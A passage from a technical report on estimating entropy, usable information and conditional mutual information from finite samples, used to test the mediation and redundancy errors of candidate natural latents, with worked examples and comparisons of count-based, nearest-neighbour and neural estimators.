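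The only relevant feature of X2 is N2, its number of heads. Since the bias is uniformly distributed, every value of N2 from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. When N2 is near 500, the number of heads in the first batch has a roughly bell-shaped distribution around N2 with a standard deviation of about 22. The randomness of the flips alone would make it about 16, and uncertainty about the bias adds the rest. If N2 is 500, the median of the first batch is about equally likely to be heads or tails, so its entropy is about 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.7 bits when N2 is 520 and 0.1 bits when it is 550, and is almost zero above 600. Wentworth and Lorell get their figure of 0.058 bits by averaging the entropy over all 1,001 values of N2 with a short script.

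An analyst who did not know the formula could collect many rows, each from a new coin, and train a predictor on N2. A smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around 500 heads would have a loss close to 0.058 bits. A cruder predictor might always guess that the two medians match, with the same confidence in every row. The medians differ in about 1.8% of rows, so even with the best choice of confidence this predictor has a loss of 0.13 bits. Fano's inequality gives the same 0.13, because it uses only the error rate. The smooth curve makes just as many wrong guesses, but its loss is lower because it is less confident in rows near 500 heads.

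The rows must come from different coins. If they all came from one coin with a bias of 0.6, the first batch would have a majority of heads in practically every row. The loss would be near zero, but so would H(Λ).

### How the measurement can mislead

A nearly constant latent passes this test whatever the observables contain, as in that last case, which is why H(Λ) belongs beside the loss.

A high loss is harder to interpret, because the cause may be either missing information or a weak predictor. Huang and colleagues tried three predictors on the same summary vectors and got losses of 34.2 bits with a linear predictor, 22.0 with a quadratic one and 20.6 with a deep network. Someone who had tried only the linear predictor might have concluded that the vector held almost no information about which shapes were present. Huang and colleagues conclude that it holds less than half of that information,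 but say this assumes the deep network is close to the best possible predictor. The small gap between the quadratic and deep network losses makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. More generally, McAllester and Stratos argue that nobody can rule out a future model that predicts far better than current ones.

Leakage between the training and held-out rows is more dangerous, because it makes the loss too low, which invalidates the upper bound. Suppose a fifth of the held-out rows are near-copies of training rows, such as neighbouring frames of a video. A predictor that has memorized the training rows will have a measured loss of 0.8 bits on a fair coin flip, when the correct value is 1 bit. Splitting by recording, person or period usually prevents this. Information can also leak between observables during preprocessing, for example if an analyst rescales X1 using an average that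 includes X2.

Choosing the best predictor by its held-out loss is a milder form of leakage. Yadavalli and colleagues did 20 training runs for each of four model sizes and selected the one with the lowest test loss, which amounts to a choice among 80 predictors. An analyst can make the choice on separate rows or replace δ with δ/80, which makes the margin about 50% wider.

### Usable information

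Sometimes the limits of the predictor are part of the question. Suppose X2 contains B only in encrypted form. With unlimited computation an observer could recover it, so H(B|X2) may be zero, but no realistic observer could use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure for such cases. They fix a class V of allowed predictors and define H_V(Λ|Xj) as the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can approach. The usable information is then

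I_V(Xj → Λ) = H_V(Λ) − H_V(Λ|Xj)

where H_V(Λ) is the lowest loss without access to Xj. If V contains every possible predictor, these are the ordinary entropy and mutual information. A smaller class can only raise H_V(Λ|Xj), so a low value still proves that the ordinary redundancy error is small.

Naming the class of predictors also makes a high loss meaningful. For example, samples can support the claim that no linear predictor gets below 34 bits, because that claim is about a definite quantity. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information is neither much too high nor much too low if the losses are bounded and the class is not too flexible. Their error margin includes a term for how well the class can fit random noise, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

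Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase when data is processed, as it does in decryption. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) also shows that two representations can appear different under a limited class of predictors and identical under a more flexible one. Two people's natural latents can therefore have small redundancy errors under V and still lack a practical translation. The translation theorem then guarantees that one latent nearly determines the other, but not that any predictor in V can compute it.

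### Stochastic redundancy loses the guarantee

The stochastic redundancy error is H(Λ|Xj) − H(Λ|X), so the natural estimate is the loss of a predictor given only Xj minus the loss of a predictor given all of X. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction to measure what a neural network's later layers add to its input layer. Both of its predictors have the same form, but one receives zeros in place of the additional information.

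Each loss is an upper bound on its own entropy, but the difference between the losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the stochastic error. Wyner's hidden bit W, from the previous section, has H(W|X1) = 0.172 and H(W|X) = 0.058, so its stochastic error is 0.114 bits. If the predictor that sees both observables learns nothing from X2, both losses are 0.172 and the estimated error is zero. If the predictor that sees only X1 is weak instead, the estimate is too high. The effect of the choice of predictor can be large in practice. Huang and colleagues estimated how much the summary vector reveals about which shapes are present beyond the list of colours and forms in the image, which is also a difference involving two losses. The estimate was 0.3 bits with a linear predictor of the shapes and 13.9 bits with a deep network. Estimates of mutual information as a difference of entropies have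 the same weakness.

If the analyst can compute H(Λ|X) from the rule for Λ instead of training a predictor, subtracting it from the loss from Xj alone gives an upper bound, with a margin for sampling error in each of the two averages. Otherwise, the loss from Xj alone is an upper bound on both versions of the redundancy error, because the stochastic error never exceeds H(Λ|Xj). For W this gives 0.172 bits, which is too high by 0.058.

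## Estimating entropy and information by counting

The mediation error combines several entropies with different signs, so prediction gives no upper bound on it. If the observables and the latent take a limited number of values, an analyst can instead estimate each entropy by counting how often each value occurs. This works well with many rows per combination of values but fails badly with few.

### The plug-in estimate and its bias

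The plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and puts them into the entropy formula. For the mediation error between two observables, it needs four entropies:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1,Λ) + H(X2,Λ) − H(X1,X2,Λ) − H(Λ)

Each of these entropy estimates is too low on average. For example, two flips of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, but the true entropy of a flip is 1 bit.

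This happens because the observed frequencies fit the sample better than any other distribution does, including the true one. If an analyst knew the true distribution P, the average of log2(1/P(x)) over the rows would be an unbiased estimate of the entropy. The plug-in estimate uses the observed distribution P̂ in place of P, which lowers that average by exactly D(P̂‖P). With many rows, 2N times this divergence in nats has approximately a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, where M is the number of possible values. The mean of a chi-squared distribution is its degrees of freedom, so the average shortfall is

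(M − 1) / 2N nats

This is only an approximation, but *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) proves that the average shortfall is at most ln(1 + (M − 1)/N) for every distribution.

The estimated mediation error is too high because the combination (X1,X2,Λ) has by far the most possible values and its entropy H(X1,X2,Λ) enters with a minus sign. The size of the excess follows from the likelihood-ratio statistic G, a standard measure of dependence in a table of counts. G equals 2n times the plug-in mutual information in nats, where n is the number of samples. If two variables with M1 and M2 possible values are independent, G has approximately a chi-squared distribution with (M1 − 1)(M2 − 1) degrees of freedom.

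For conditional mutual information, there is one table for each value of Λ, and the estimate is the average over the tables, weighted by their rows. A table with n rows contributes (n/N) × G/2n = G/2N, so its size cancels. If Λ has L values and mediates perfectly, the expected estimate is therefore

L (M1 − 1)(M2 − 1) / 2N nats

when the true value is zero.

### The shared bit with 10,000 rows

In the shared-bit example, B mediates exactly, so any estimated mediation error comes from sampling. M1 and M2 are the numbers of values X1 and X2 can take once Λ is known. Given B, only the k noise bits of X1 can vary, so M1 is 2^k. The first bit of X2 can still differ from B, so M2 is 2^(k+1). With two noise bits and 10,000 rows, the excess is 2 × 3 × 7 / 20,000 = 0.0021 nats, or 0.003 bits. Counting all eight values of X1 would give 0.007 bits.

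The formula assumes that each possible combination of values appears several times. The last column below drops this assumption and averages over the possible counts in each cell:

| Private noise bits | Excess by the formula | Actual expected excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 302 | 7.6 |

With six noise bits there are 16,384 possible pairs of X1 and X2, more than the number of rows. The estimated error of B is then 0.86 bits, although the dependence to explain is only 0.714 bits. With ten noise bits the formula gives 302 bits, which is impossible because the error can't exceed the ten bits of entropy that X1 has once B is known.

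Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem. With six noise bits, the estimate varies by only about 0.01 bits between samples, so an analyst would report roughly 0.86 ± 0.01 bits for a quantity whose true value is zero. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error in such cases, and that estimates can remain badly biased even after the usual corrections.

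Counting understates the redundancy error, which is more dangerous than overstating it. With ten noise bits, the plug-in estimate of H(B|X2) is about 0.17 bits instead of 0.286, because many values of X2 appear only once or twice and so seem to determine B. A predictor's held-out loss doesn't have this problem.

The estimated difference in mediation error between two latents can be much more accurate than either estimate. With six noise bits, the estimated error is 1.58 bits for a constant latent and 0.86 bits for B, and the difference of 0.72 bits is close to the true 0.714. When Λ is a function of X1, the constant latent's estimated error minus Λ's equals the estimate of I(Λ;X2), which needs only a small table of counts. So counting can accurately estimate how much dependence B explains even when it can't accurately estimate how much remains.

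### Correcting the bias

The Miller-Madow correction adds (M̂ − 1)/2N nats to each entropy estimate, where M̂ is the number of values that appear in the data. It helps when nearly all the possible values have appeared. With six noise bits, only about 6,100 of the 16,384 pairs appear, so the correction is too small. Adding more terms of the same expansion doesn't solve this in general, because the next term contains the sum of 1/p over all values, which can be arbitrarily large if some values are very rare.

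The jackknife estimates the bias from the data. It recomputes the entropy N times, leaving out a different row each time, and combines the results:

Ĥ_JK = N × Ĥ − (N − 1) × (average of the leave-one-out estimates)

If the bias is exactly −c/N for a constant c, then Ĥ averages H − c/N and the leave-one-out estimates average H − c/(N − 1). The formula then gives, on average, (NH − c) − ((N − 1)H − c) = H, so the bias cancels. When most values are rare, the bias doesn't shrink in proportion to 1/N, so some of it remains.

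Bayesian estimators start from a prior over the possible distributions. The most common is a Dirichlet prior, which in its simplest use amounts to adding a pseudo-count to every cell before the frequencies are computed. With six noise bits and a pseudo-count of 1, the estimated joint entropy of X1 and X2 is 13.8 bits. The true value is 13.3 and the maximum is 14, so the pseudo-counts have made the distribution look too uniform. The estimated dependence between X1 and X2 drops to about 0.2 bits.

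Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek argued that the problem comes from the prior. When there are many cells, almost all distributions drawn from a Dirichlet prior with a given pseudo-count have nearly the same entropy, so the prior largely determines the estimate. Their estimator mixes priors with different pseudo-counts so that all entropies are about equally likely before any data are seen. Jiao and colleagues proved that an estimator using any single pseudo-count still needs many more rows than there are possible values.

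The Chao-Shen estimator corrects for values that haven't appeared in the sample. The share of rows whose value occurs only once is a good estimate of the total probability of these unseen values. With six noise bits this share is about 34%, so the estimator scales the observed frequencies down to a total of 66%. It then divides each value's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a value this rare would appear in the sample, which gives rare values more weight to make up for the unseen ones.

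A permutation correction works on the mediation error as a whole. The analyst shuffles X1 among the rows that have the same value of Λ, recomputes the plug-in estimate, repeats this many times and subtracts the average. Shuffling removes any dependence given Λ but preserves how often each value occurs, so what remains is pure bias. (The same shuffles also provide a test of conditional independence.)

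The expected estimates with six noise bits and 10,000 rows are:

| Method | Mediation error of B | Mediation error of a constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0 | 0.714 |
| Plug-in | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| Miller-Madow | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Jackknife | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Permutation | 0 | 0.35 |
| Chao-Shen | −0.05 | 0.66 |

The permutation correction is exact for B but gives only half the error of the constant latent. Shuffled data fills more cells than dependent data, so its estimate has more bias and the correction subtracts too much. An analyst who relied on this correction could accept a latent that leaves a lot of dependence unexplained. The Chao-Shen estimator does best overall here, although it gives a slightly negative value for B because it corrects each entropy separately.

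### How many rows the best methods need

All of these corrections reduce the bias, but Miller-Madow and the jackknife, like the plug-in estimate, are reliable in the worst case only when N is much larger than M. The worst case is over all distributions with M possible values (most of the literature writes k for M). Jiao and colleagues show this requirement for Miller-Madow, and Paninski had already reached the same conclusion for the jackknife.

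*Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2015) describes a method that needs only about M/log M rows. Valiant and Valiant had earlier proved that no method can need fewer, up to a constant factor. Below some multiple of M/log M rows, every estimator has less than a 51% chance of getting within half a bit of the entropy for at least one distribution.

Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, found how the error depends on N. Up to constant factors, the worst-case expected squared error in nats is

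(M / (N ln M))² + (ln M)² / N for the best estimator

(M / N)² + (ln M)² / N for the plug-in estimate

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The best methods reduce the bias by a factor of about ln M and leave the variance essentially unchanged. Once N exceeds roughly (M/ln M)², the variance dominates and the plug-in estimate is as good as any other, up to a constant factor. In the shared-bit example, that threshold is a few hundred rows with two noise bits and nearly 3 million with six.

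A factor of ln M is a modest gain when M is the product of several alphabet sizes. With ten noise bits, M is 4.2 million and M/ln M is about 275,000, so a sample of 10,000 rows is far too small for any guarantee about the joint entropy. The guarantees also require a known upper bound on the number of values, which McAllester and Stratos point out is essential. Testing whether the mediation error is zero can take fewer rows than estimating it, as a later section explains.

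### Inferring the values that have not appeared

Entropy depends on how many values have each probability, not on which values they are. Valiant and Valiant therefore reduce the sample to its fingerprint, which lists how many values appear once, how many appear twice, and so on. In one of their examples, a sample of ten animals contains five mice, three birds, a cat and a dog. Two species appear once, one appears three times and one appears five times, so the fingerprint is (2, 0, 1, 0, 1).

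The sample's fingerprint, which is the number of values that appear once, twice and so on, carries information about the values missing from the sample. In 500 draws from 1,000 equally likely values, about 303 values appear once, 76 twice and 13 three times, while 607 do not appear at all. The plug-in estimate is about 8.5 bits, below the true entropy of 9.97 bits. But a distribution with only 400 equally likely values would produce many more repeats, so the small number of repeats shows that many values are missing.

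The method searches for a distribution that would produce a fingerprint like the observed one, and uses that distribution's entropy as the estimate. A reviewer's summary published by NeurIPS describes it as solving two linear programs to find the simplest plausible set of probabilities. Valiant and Valiant prove that about M/(ε² log M) rows are enough for an error of ε. Wu and Yang's formula reduces this to about M/(ε log M) for their own estimator, as long as variance is not the larger source of error.

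### Replacing the entropy function near zero

Another approach changes the function applied to each count. Entropy in nats is the sum of p × ln(1/p) over all values, and p × ln(1/p) is hard to estimate near p = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With a fixed number of rows, no entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution, because the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities and entropy is not. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, avoid this by letting the number of rows vary. One of their estimators draws a value and keeps sampling until that value appears again. If this happens on the nth further draw, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n − 1) nats. It is unbiased, but the number of draws it needs can't be known in advance.

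With a fixed dataset, the alternative is to replace p × ln(1/p) with a polynomial that approximates it, because powers of p are easy to estimate without bias. If a value has probability p, the fraction of pairs of rows in which both rows have that value is an unbiased estimate of p², and the corresponding fraction of triples is an unbiased estimate of p³. The only remaining bias is the difference between the polynomial and p × ln(1/p).

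Paninski tried using one polynomial for all probabilities from 0 to 1, but the reduction in bias came with a huge increase in variance. Wu and Yang, and independently Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, solved this by using the polynomial only for rare values. For 100,000 possible values, Wu and Yang's procedure is:

1. Count how often each value appears.
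2. If a value appears more than 18 times, use its plug-in term plus 1/2N, as in Miller-Madow.
3. Otherwise, use the polynomial of degree 18 that best approximates p × ln(1/p) for probabilities up to about 40/N, with unbiased estimates of the powers of p.
4. Add up the results.

The cut-off and the degree both grow in proportion to ln M, which explains the first term of the error formula. The best polynomial approximation of degree d on the interval from 0 to w has an error of roughly w/d². Since w is proportional to ln M / N and d is proportional to ln M, the error per value is about 1/(N ln M), and the total over M values is about M/(N ln M).

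Jiao and colleagues' version doesn't require knowing M. With N rows it performs about as well as the plug-in estimate does with N ln N rows, which they describe as an increase in the effective sample size. Suresh, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove a related result for every individual distribution, not only the worst one. Their estimator uses 2N rows to match the plug-in estimate with N√(log N) rows.

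Wu and Yang tested their estimator on samples of 1,000 to 30 million rows from four distributions over 100,000 values. With 1,000 to 5,000 rows, it was much more accurate than Miller-Madow, about as accurate as the Valiants' method, and usually better than the estimators of Paninski and of Jiao and colleagues. For example, if all 100,000 values are equally likely, the true entropy is 16.6 bits, but with 5,000 rows the plug-in estimate is about 12.2 bits and Miller-Madow raises it only to 12.9. With abundant data, all the methods were accurate.

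### Why no method can do better

The lower bound comes from pairs of distributions that have different entropies but produce nearly identical samples. A uniform distribution over M values and a uniform distribution over a random half of them differ in entropy by 1 bit, but an analyst can tell their samples apart by counting matching pairs of rows. With M = 100,000 and 2,000 rows, the first gives about 20 matching pairs and the second about 40.

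To hide the difference, the proof must give both distributions the same expected number of matching pairs of rows. This number depends on the average squared probability, so the proof adjusts the mix of common and rare values until the averages agree. Counts of matching triples, which depend on the average cubed probability, could still reveal the difference, so the proof makes those averages agree too, and so on up to groups of about ln M matching rows. A sample of about M/ln M rows then contains almost no information about which distribution it came from.

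Wu and Yang show that the entropies can still differ by an amount that depends on how poorly a polynomial of degree about ln M approximates the logarithm near zero. Essentially the same approximation problem limits their estimator, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant.

### Which estimator to use

The worst-case theory doesn't determine which method is best on ordinary data. In *To BEE or Not to BEE*, La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025) compared 18 estimators on randomly generated distributions with 256 to 262,144 possible combinations of values. Unlike most earlier comparisons, theirs included mutual information and conditional mutual information. They recommend Chao-Shen and a later method, Chao-Wang-Jost. These two methods needed the fewest rows for their estimates to stabilize.

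With 256 combinations and 64 rows, their results imply a typical error in mutual information of 1.18 bits for the plug-in estimate, 1.02 for Miller-Madow, 0.42 for Chao-Shen and 0.39 for Chao-Wang-Jost. With 1,024 rows, the errors were 0.15, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.05 bits, in the same order.

Applying this to mediation errors requires caution for two reasons. La Torre and colleagues count Chao-Wang-Jost as stable from 64 rows, but an error of 0.39 bits is larger than most useful tolerances. For conditional mutual information, the two recommended methods had a smaller advantage, and some older estimators did as well or better when there were few possible combinations. The 18 estimators also didn't include those of the Valiants, Wu and Yang, or Jiao and colleagues.

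*Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) fills part of this gap for entropy. In its comparison, Chao-Shen, a linear-programming estimator of the Valiants' kind and a new method performed about equally well. All three were much better than Miller-Madow and the plug-in estimate when there were fewer rows than possible values. *SENECA* (2026) introduces another estimator for small samples, which had low error on them and came within a few percentage points of the best method on larger ones. In the simulations in *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025), the proposed estimator gave values that were too low in small samples but became more accurate than Jiao and colleagues' method as the samples grew.

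Bayesian methods have had more mixed results. In La Torre and colleagues' tests, the Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek estimator was accurate for mutual information with 256 combinations and at least 512 rows, but its entropy estimates did not converge within the sample sizes they tried. Grassberger's *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (2021) also reports a disagreement with Bayesian estimates of mutual information.

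Chao-Shen or Chao-Wang-Jost is therefore a reasonable default, but the plug-in estimate is worth reporting too. In one of La Torre and colleagues' examples, a short program that classifies triangles, the plug-in estimate of a conditional mutual information was 0.004 nats, while Chao-Shen gave 0.127 nats from the same 500 rows. A gap this large suggests that the data are too sparse to give a reliable estimate.

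A confidence interval that makes no assumptions about the distribution is usually too wide to be useful. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) tested such intervals on a single bit sent over a line with a 10% error rate. With 100,000 rows, the simplest interval ran from 0.38 to 0.69 bits around a true value of 0.53, and a refined version ran from 0.516 to 0.551. The width grows quickly with the number of possible values. For X1 and X2 with six noise bits and 10,000 rows, the simplest interval covers the whole possible range from 0 to 7 bits.

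In such cases, it is better to follow Paninski's recommendation and replace each variable with a coarser version, chosen without looking at the data, that has few enough values to count reliably. Coarsening X1 and X2 can't increase their dependence given Λ, so the true mediation error is at least as large as the coarse one. The candidate therefore fails if the coarse error is clearly above the tolerance, but it may still fail if the coarse error is near zero, because X1 and X2 may be dependent in details that the coarse version leaves out.

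## Estimators for continuous and high-dimensional data

Counting fails for continuous observables, because almost every row has a value of its own. The alternatives use distances between rows, or a trained neural network, to estimate how much more probable each pair of values is than it would be under independence. Most of them target ordinary mutual information, so an analyst has to adapt them to get a mediation error. One general way is the chain rule:

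I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1; X2,Λ) − I(X1;Λ)

This turns any estimator of mutual information into an estimator of mediation error, but the errors in the two terms don't necessarily cancel.

The direction of an estimator's error matters as much as its size, because overestimating a latent's mediation or redundancy error may lead the analyst to reject a good latent, while underestimating it may lead them to accept a bad one. Most of these methods underestimate in the hardest cases.

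### Distances to nearest neighbours

The standard method for data with few dimensions comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It has three steps:

1. For each row, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, where the distance between two rows is the larger of their distance in X1 and their distance in X2.
2. Count the rows that are closer than this in X1 alone (n1) and in X2 alone (n2).
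3. Average over the rows:

I(X1;X2) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n1 + 1) + ψ(n2 + 1)] nats

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. For whole numbers, ψ(n) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n − 1) − 0.577.

The formula compares the share of rows near a point with the share expected under independence. Suppose N = 10,000 and k = 5. If about 212 rows are within the distance in X1 and about 212 are within it in X2, about five would be within it in both by chance, and the row contributes roughly zero. If only 50 rows are that close in each observable, five joint neighbours are far more than expected by chance, and the row contributes 4.1 bits. Using the same distance for all three counts makes the volumes of the neighbourhoods cancel, so the method does not need to estimate a density.

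Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error in any distribution they tried when the variables were independent, and they conjectured that the formula is exact in that case. This is useful for estimating the mediation error, because a perfect mediator leaves the observables independent within each value of Λ.

For a continuous Λ there is a conditional form, which Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, credit to Frenzel and Pompe. It finds the kth neighbour in the space of X1, X2 and Λ together and then computes

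I(X1;X2|Λ) ≈ ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n1Λ + 1) + ψ(n2Λ + 1) − ψ(nΛ + 1)] nats

where n1Λ counts the rows that are closer than that neighbour in both X1 and Λ, n2Λ does the same for X2 and Λ, and nΛ for Λ alone.

With discrete variables, the distance to the kth neighbour can be zero, or many rows can be tied at that distance. An earlier method by Gao, Kannan, Oh and Viswanath replaces k with the number of tied rows when the distance is zero. Mesner and Shalizi always replace k with the number of rows at or within the distance. If 40 rows tied for fifth place and k stayed at 5, the other neighbour counts would include all 40 and the estimate would be too low.

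A Λ with many dimensions causes a worse problem. Mesner and Shalizi note that all these conditional estimates, including their own, tend to zero as the dimension of Λ grows. The distance to the kth neighbour then depends almost entirely on Λ. Rows within that distance in Λ are automatically within it in X1 and X2 too, so each count plus one is about k, and the formula gives approximately ψ(k) − ψ(k) − ψ(k) + ψ(k) = 0. Adding irrelevant components to a poor candidate could therefore make it appear to mediate.

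Strong dependence also pushes the estimate down. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that nearest-neighbour methods need a number of rows that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. For two single-number observables, getting within ε nats of the true value I takes at least about e^(I − ε) rows. This is because n1 + 1 and n2 + 1 can never be less than k, so Kraskov and colleagues' formula can never exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 5,000 rows and k = 5, this ceiling is 10.1 bits, but if X2 is X1 plus noise 10,000 times smaller than the range of X1, the true value is about 13.3 bits.

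In practice the estimate is too low even when the true value is well below the ceiling. The method assumes that the density is constant inside each neighbourhood, but strongly dependent data lie along a thin ridge that fills only a small part of the neighbourhood. Gao and colleagues correct for this by fitting a smaller, rotated box to the neighbours.

With few dimensions, this underestimation is mostly harmless for mediation, because a candidate with a true error of 13 bits still fails if the estimate is 8 bits. It matters more for the chain rule, because both terms can be large even when their difference is small.

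### Lower bounds from a trained critic

Neural estimators can handle images and text. Many of them train a critic, a network T that gives a score to each pair (x1, x2), high for pairs that occur together and low for pairs from unrelated rows. The Donsker-Varadhan bound turns the scores into information:

I(X1;X2) ≥ E[T over real pairs] − ln E[e^T over shuffled pairs] nats

The estimator MINE trains the critic to maximize the right-hand side. The best critic is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability to its probability under independence, and it makes the two sides equal.

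In the shared-bit example, this ratio is 1.9 when the first bits match and 0.1 when they differ. The second term is zero, and the first is 0.95 × log2(1.9) + 0.05 × log2(0.1) = 0.714 bits, the true value. An overconfident critic that uses ratios of 1.98 and 0.02 gives 0.654 bits, and one with constant output gives zero.

The guarantee applies to exact averages. With samples, the second term is unreliable because a few rare pairs can dominate the average of e^T. McAllester and Stratos show that an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N samples. If the missing pairs have high scores, the second term is too small and the lower bound can exceed the true value. SMILE, a variant of MINE, limits the scores in that term, which makes the estimate more stable but no longer a true lower bound.

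InfoNCE, the most common alternative, works on batches of K real pairs. For each x1 in the batch, it compares the score of its own partner with the average score of all K candidates:

I(X1;X2) ≥ average over i of ln [ e^T(x1i, x2i) / ( (1/K) × Σj e^T(x1i, x2j) ) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the true partner, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed ln K nats. A batch of 128 gives a limit of 7 bits.

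The analyst can apply InfoNCE directly to the mediation error by drawing the K candidates from rows with the same value of Λ. The limit rarely matters here, since an error near 7 bits would disqualify the latent variable anyway. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) maps the variables to fewer dimensions, then uses a conditional InfoNCE bound in place of a conditional independence test.

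With the chain rule, however, the limit can hide a large error. In the shared-bit example with ten private noise bits, let Λ be the noise bits of X1. This latent leaves all 0.714 bits unexplained. The exact chain rule gives 10.714 − 10 = 0.714, but with a batch of 128 neither InfoNCE estimate can exceed 7 bits, so the estimated difference would be close to zero.

A critic's estimate on held-out rows is therefore too low on average, apart from the rare-pair problem. If the estimate is clearly above the tolerance, the candidate fails. If it is near zero, either the latent mediates or the critic has missed the remaining dependence.

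### Redrawing one observable given the latent

A classifier can estimate the mediation error without the chain rule. It is trained to distinguish real rows from rows in a second copy of the dataset, where X1 is a fresh draw given Λ. If Λ mediates, the two sets have the same distribution and the classifier can do no better than chance. It assigns each row a probability p of being real, and with equal numbers of real and redrawn rows, p/(1 − p) estimates the ratio of the real density to the redrawn density. The average of log2(p/(1 − p)) over the real rows estimates I(X1;X2|Λ).

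In the shared-bit example with the constant latent, redrawing X1 means shuffling it across all rows. The first bits match in 95% of real rows and 50% of redrawn ones, so the ideal classifier gives matching rows p = 0.95/1.45 = 0.655 and a ratio of 1.9, as before. With Λ = B, X1 is shuffled only among rows with the same B. The bits then match 95% of the time in both sets, so every ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero.

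If Λ is continuous, no two rows share a value, so the analyst needs a model to draw samples from. *CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) draws them using either a generative network or the nearest neighbours in Λ, then puts the classifier's likelihood ratios into the Donsker-Varadhan bound. It also describes a chain-rule version with one classifier per term.

An imperfect redraw has a predictable effect. If the model draws from g(X1|Λ) instead of the true P(X1|Λ), the divergence between the real and redrawn data is

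I(X1;X2|Λ) + average of D( P(X1|Λ) ‖ g(X1|Λ) )

The second term is never negative, so a poor generator can only increase the quantity the classifier estimates. A weak classifier underestimates this total, so the estimate can be too high or too low. One way to check the generator is to train another classifier on X1 and Λ without X2. If this classifier can distinguish real rows from redrawn ones, the generator is inaccurate.

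### Modelling the distributions

The difference-of-entropies method trains two models to predict X1, one from Λ alone and one from Λ and X2, and subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. As with the stochastic redundancy error, the difference can be too high or too low. It is too low if the second model fails to use X2.

McAllester and Stratos tested the unconditional version on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables. When the true information was 153 bits, it gave 150, MINE gave 50, and an InfoNCE-type estimator reached its limit of 7. These are best-case results because McAllester and Stratos used the true value to tune each method's settings.

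On real text, the estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English-German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the correct value is zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of this size is small next to 120 bits but far too large for estimating a mediation error of 0.1.

Normalizing flows are invertible networks that transform each observable to follow a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Invertible changes to either observable preserve their mutual information, so the analyst can compute it from the transformed data. The simplest version fits a joint normal distribution and computes ½ log(det Σ1 det Σ2 / det Σ12), where Σ1 and Σ2 are the covariance matrices of the transformed observables and Σ12 is their joint covariance matrix. This is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. To condition on Λ, the networks and covariances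 would have to depend on it.

If each reshaped observable is normal, this version's estimate can be too low but not too high, because a joint normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. The estimate leaves out any dependence that the covariance doesn't capture. Imperfect reshaping can add errors in either direction.

Diffusion methods add noise to the data gradually and train networks to estimate the score, which is the direction in which a noisy point becomes more probable. In MINDE's conditional version, one score s_c uses X2 and another, s_u, doesn't. With suitable scaling of the noise,

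I(X1;X2) ≈ ½ × ∫ E‖s_c − s_u‖² dt nats

where t measures the amount of noise. For a mediation error, both networks would also receive Λ. *InfoBridge* replaces the scores with the drifts of random paths between data points, and its image experiments (*InfoBridge*, 2025) used 100,000 training images.

The integrand is a square, so when the true value is zero, any disagreement between the two networks raises the estimate. MINDE therefore errs upward near perfect mediation, which is the safer direction. It can err downward when the dependence is strong, because even the smallest amount of noise it uses blurs fine detail.

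### Benchmarks with known answers

The usual starting point is a set of 40 tasks from *Beyond Normal* (Czyż et al., 2023). The tasks have 1 to 50 dimensions per observable and include normal, heavy-tailed and spiral-shaped data. *RFMI* (2025) tested a method related to diffusion on them with 100,000 training rows, and found that it performed as well as or better than MINE, InfoNCE and difference of entropies. The tasks are a limited guide to mediation because none of them conditions on a third variable. They also don't test accuracy near zero, since the smallest true mutual information is 0.26 bits.

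Estimators are hard to test on images and text because the true mutual information is hard to know. Most benchmarks get around this by pairing items from the same class, such as two different pictures of the digit 7. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) proves that the information between the items equals the information between their labels if each item reveals its label and the items share nothing else. With ten equally common digits, that is log2(10) = 3.32 bits. In this report's terms, the label is an exact natural latent of such pairs, since it mediates and each picture determines it. An analyst can therefore use the same data to test an estimator of mediation error. The true error is zero if the candidate latent is the digit, and log2(5) = 2.32 bits if it is only whether the digit is odd or even.

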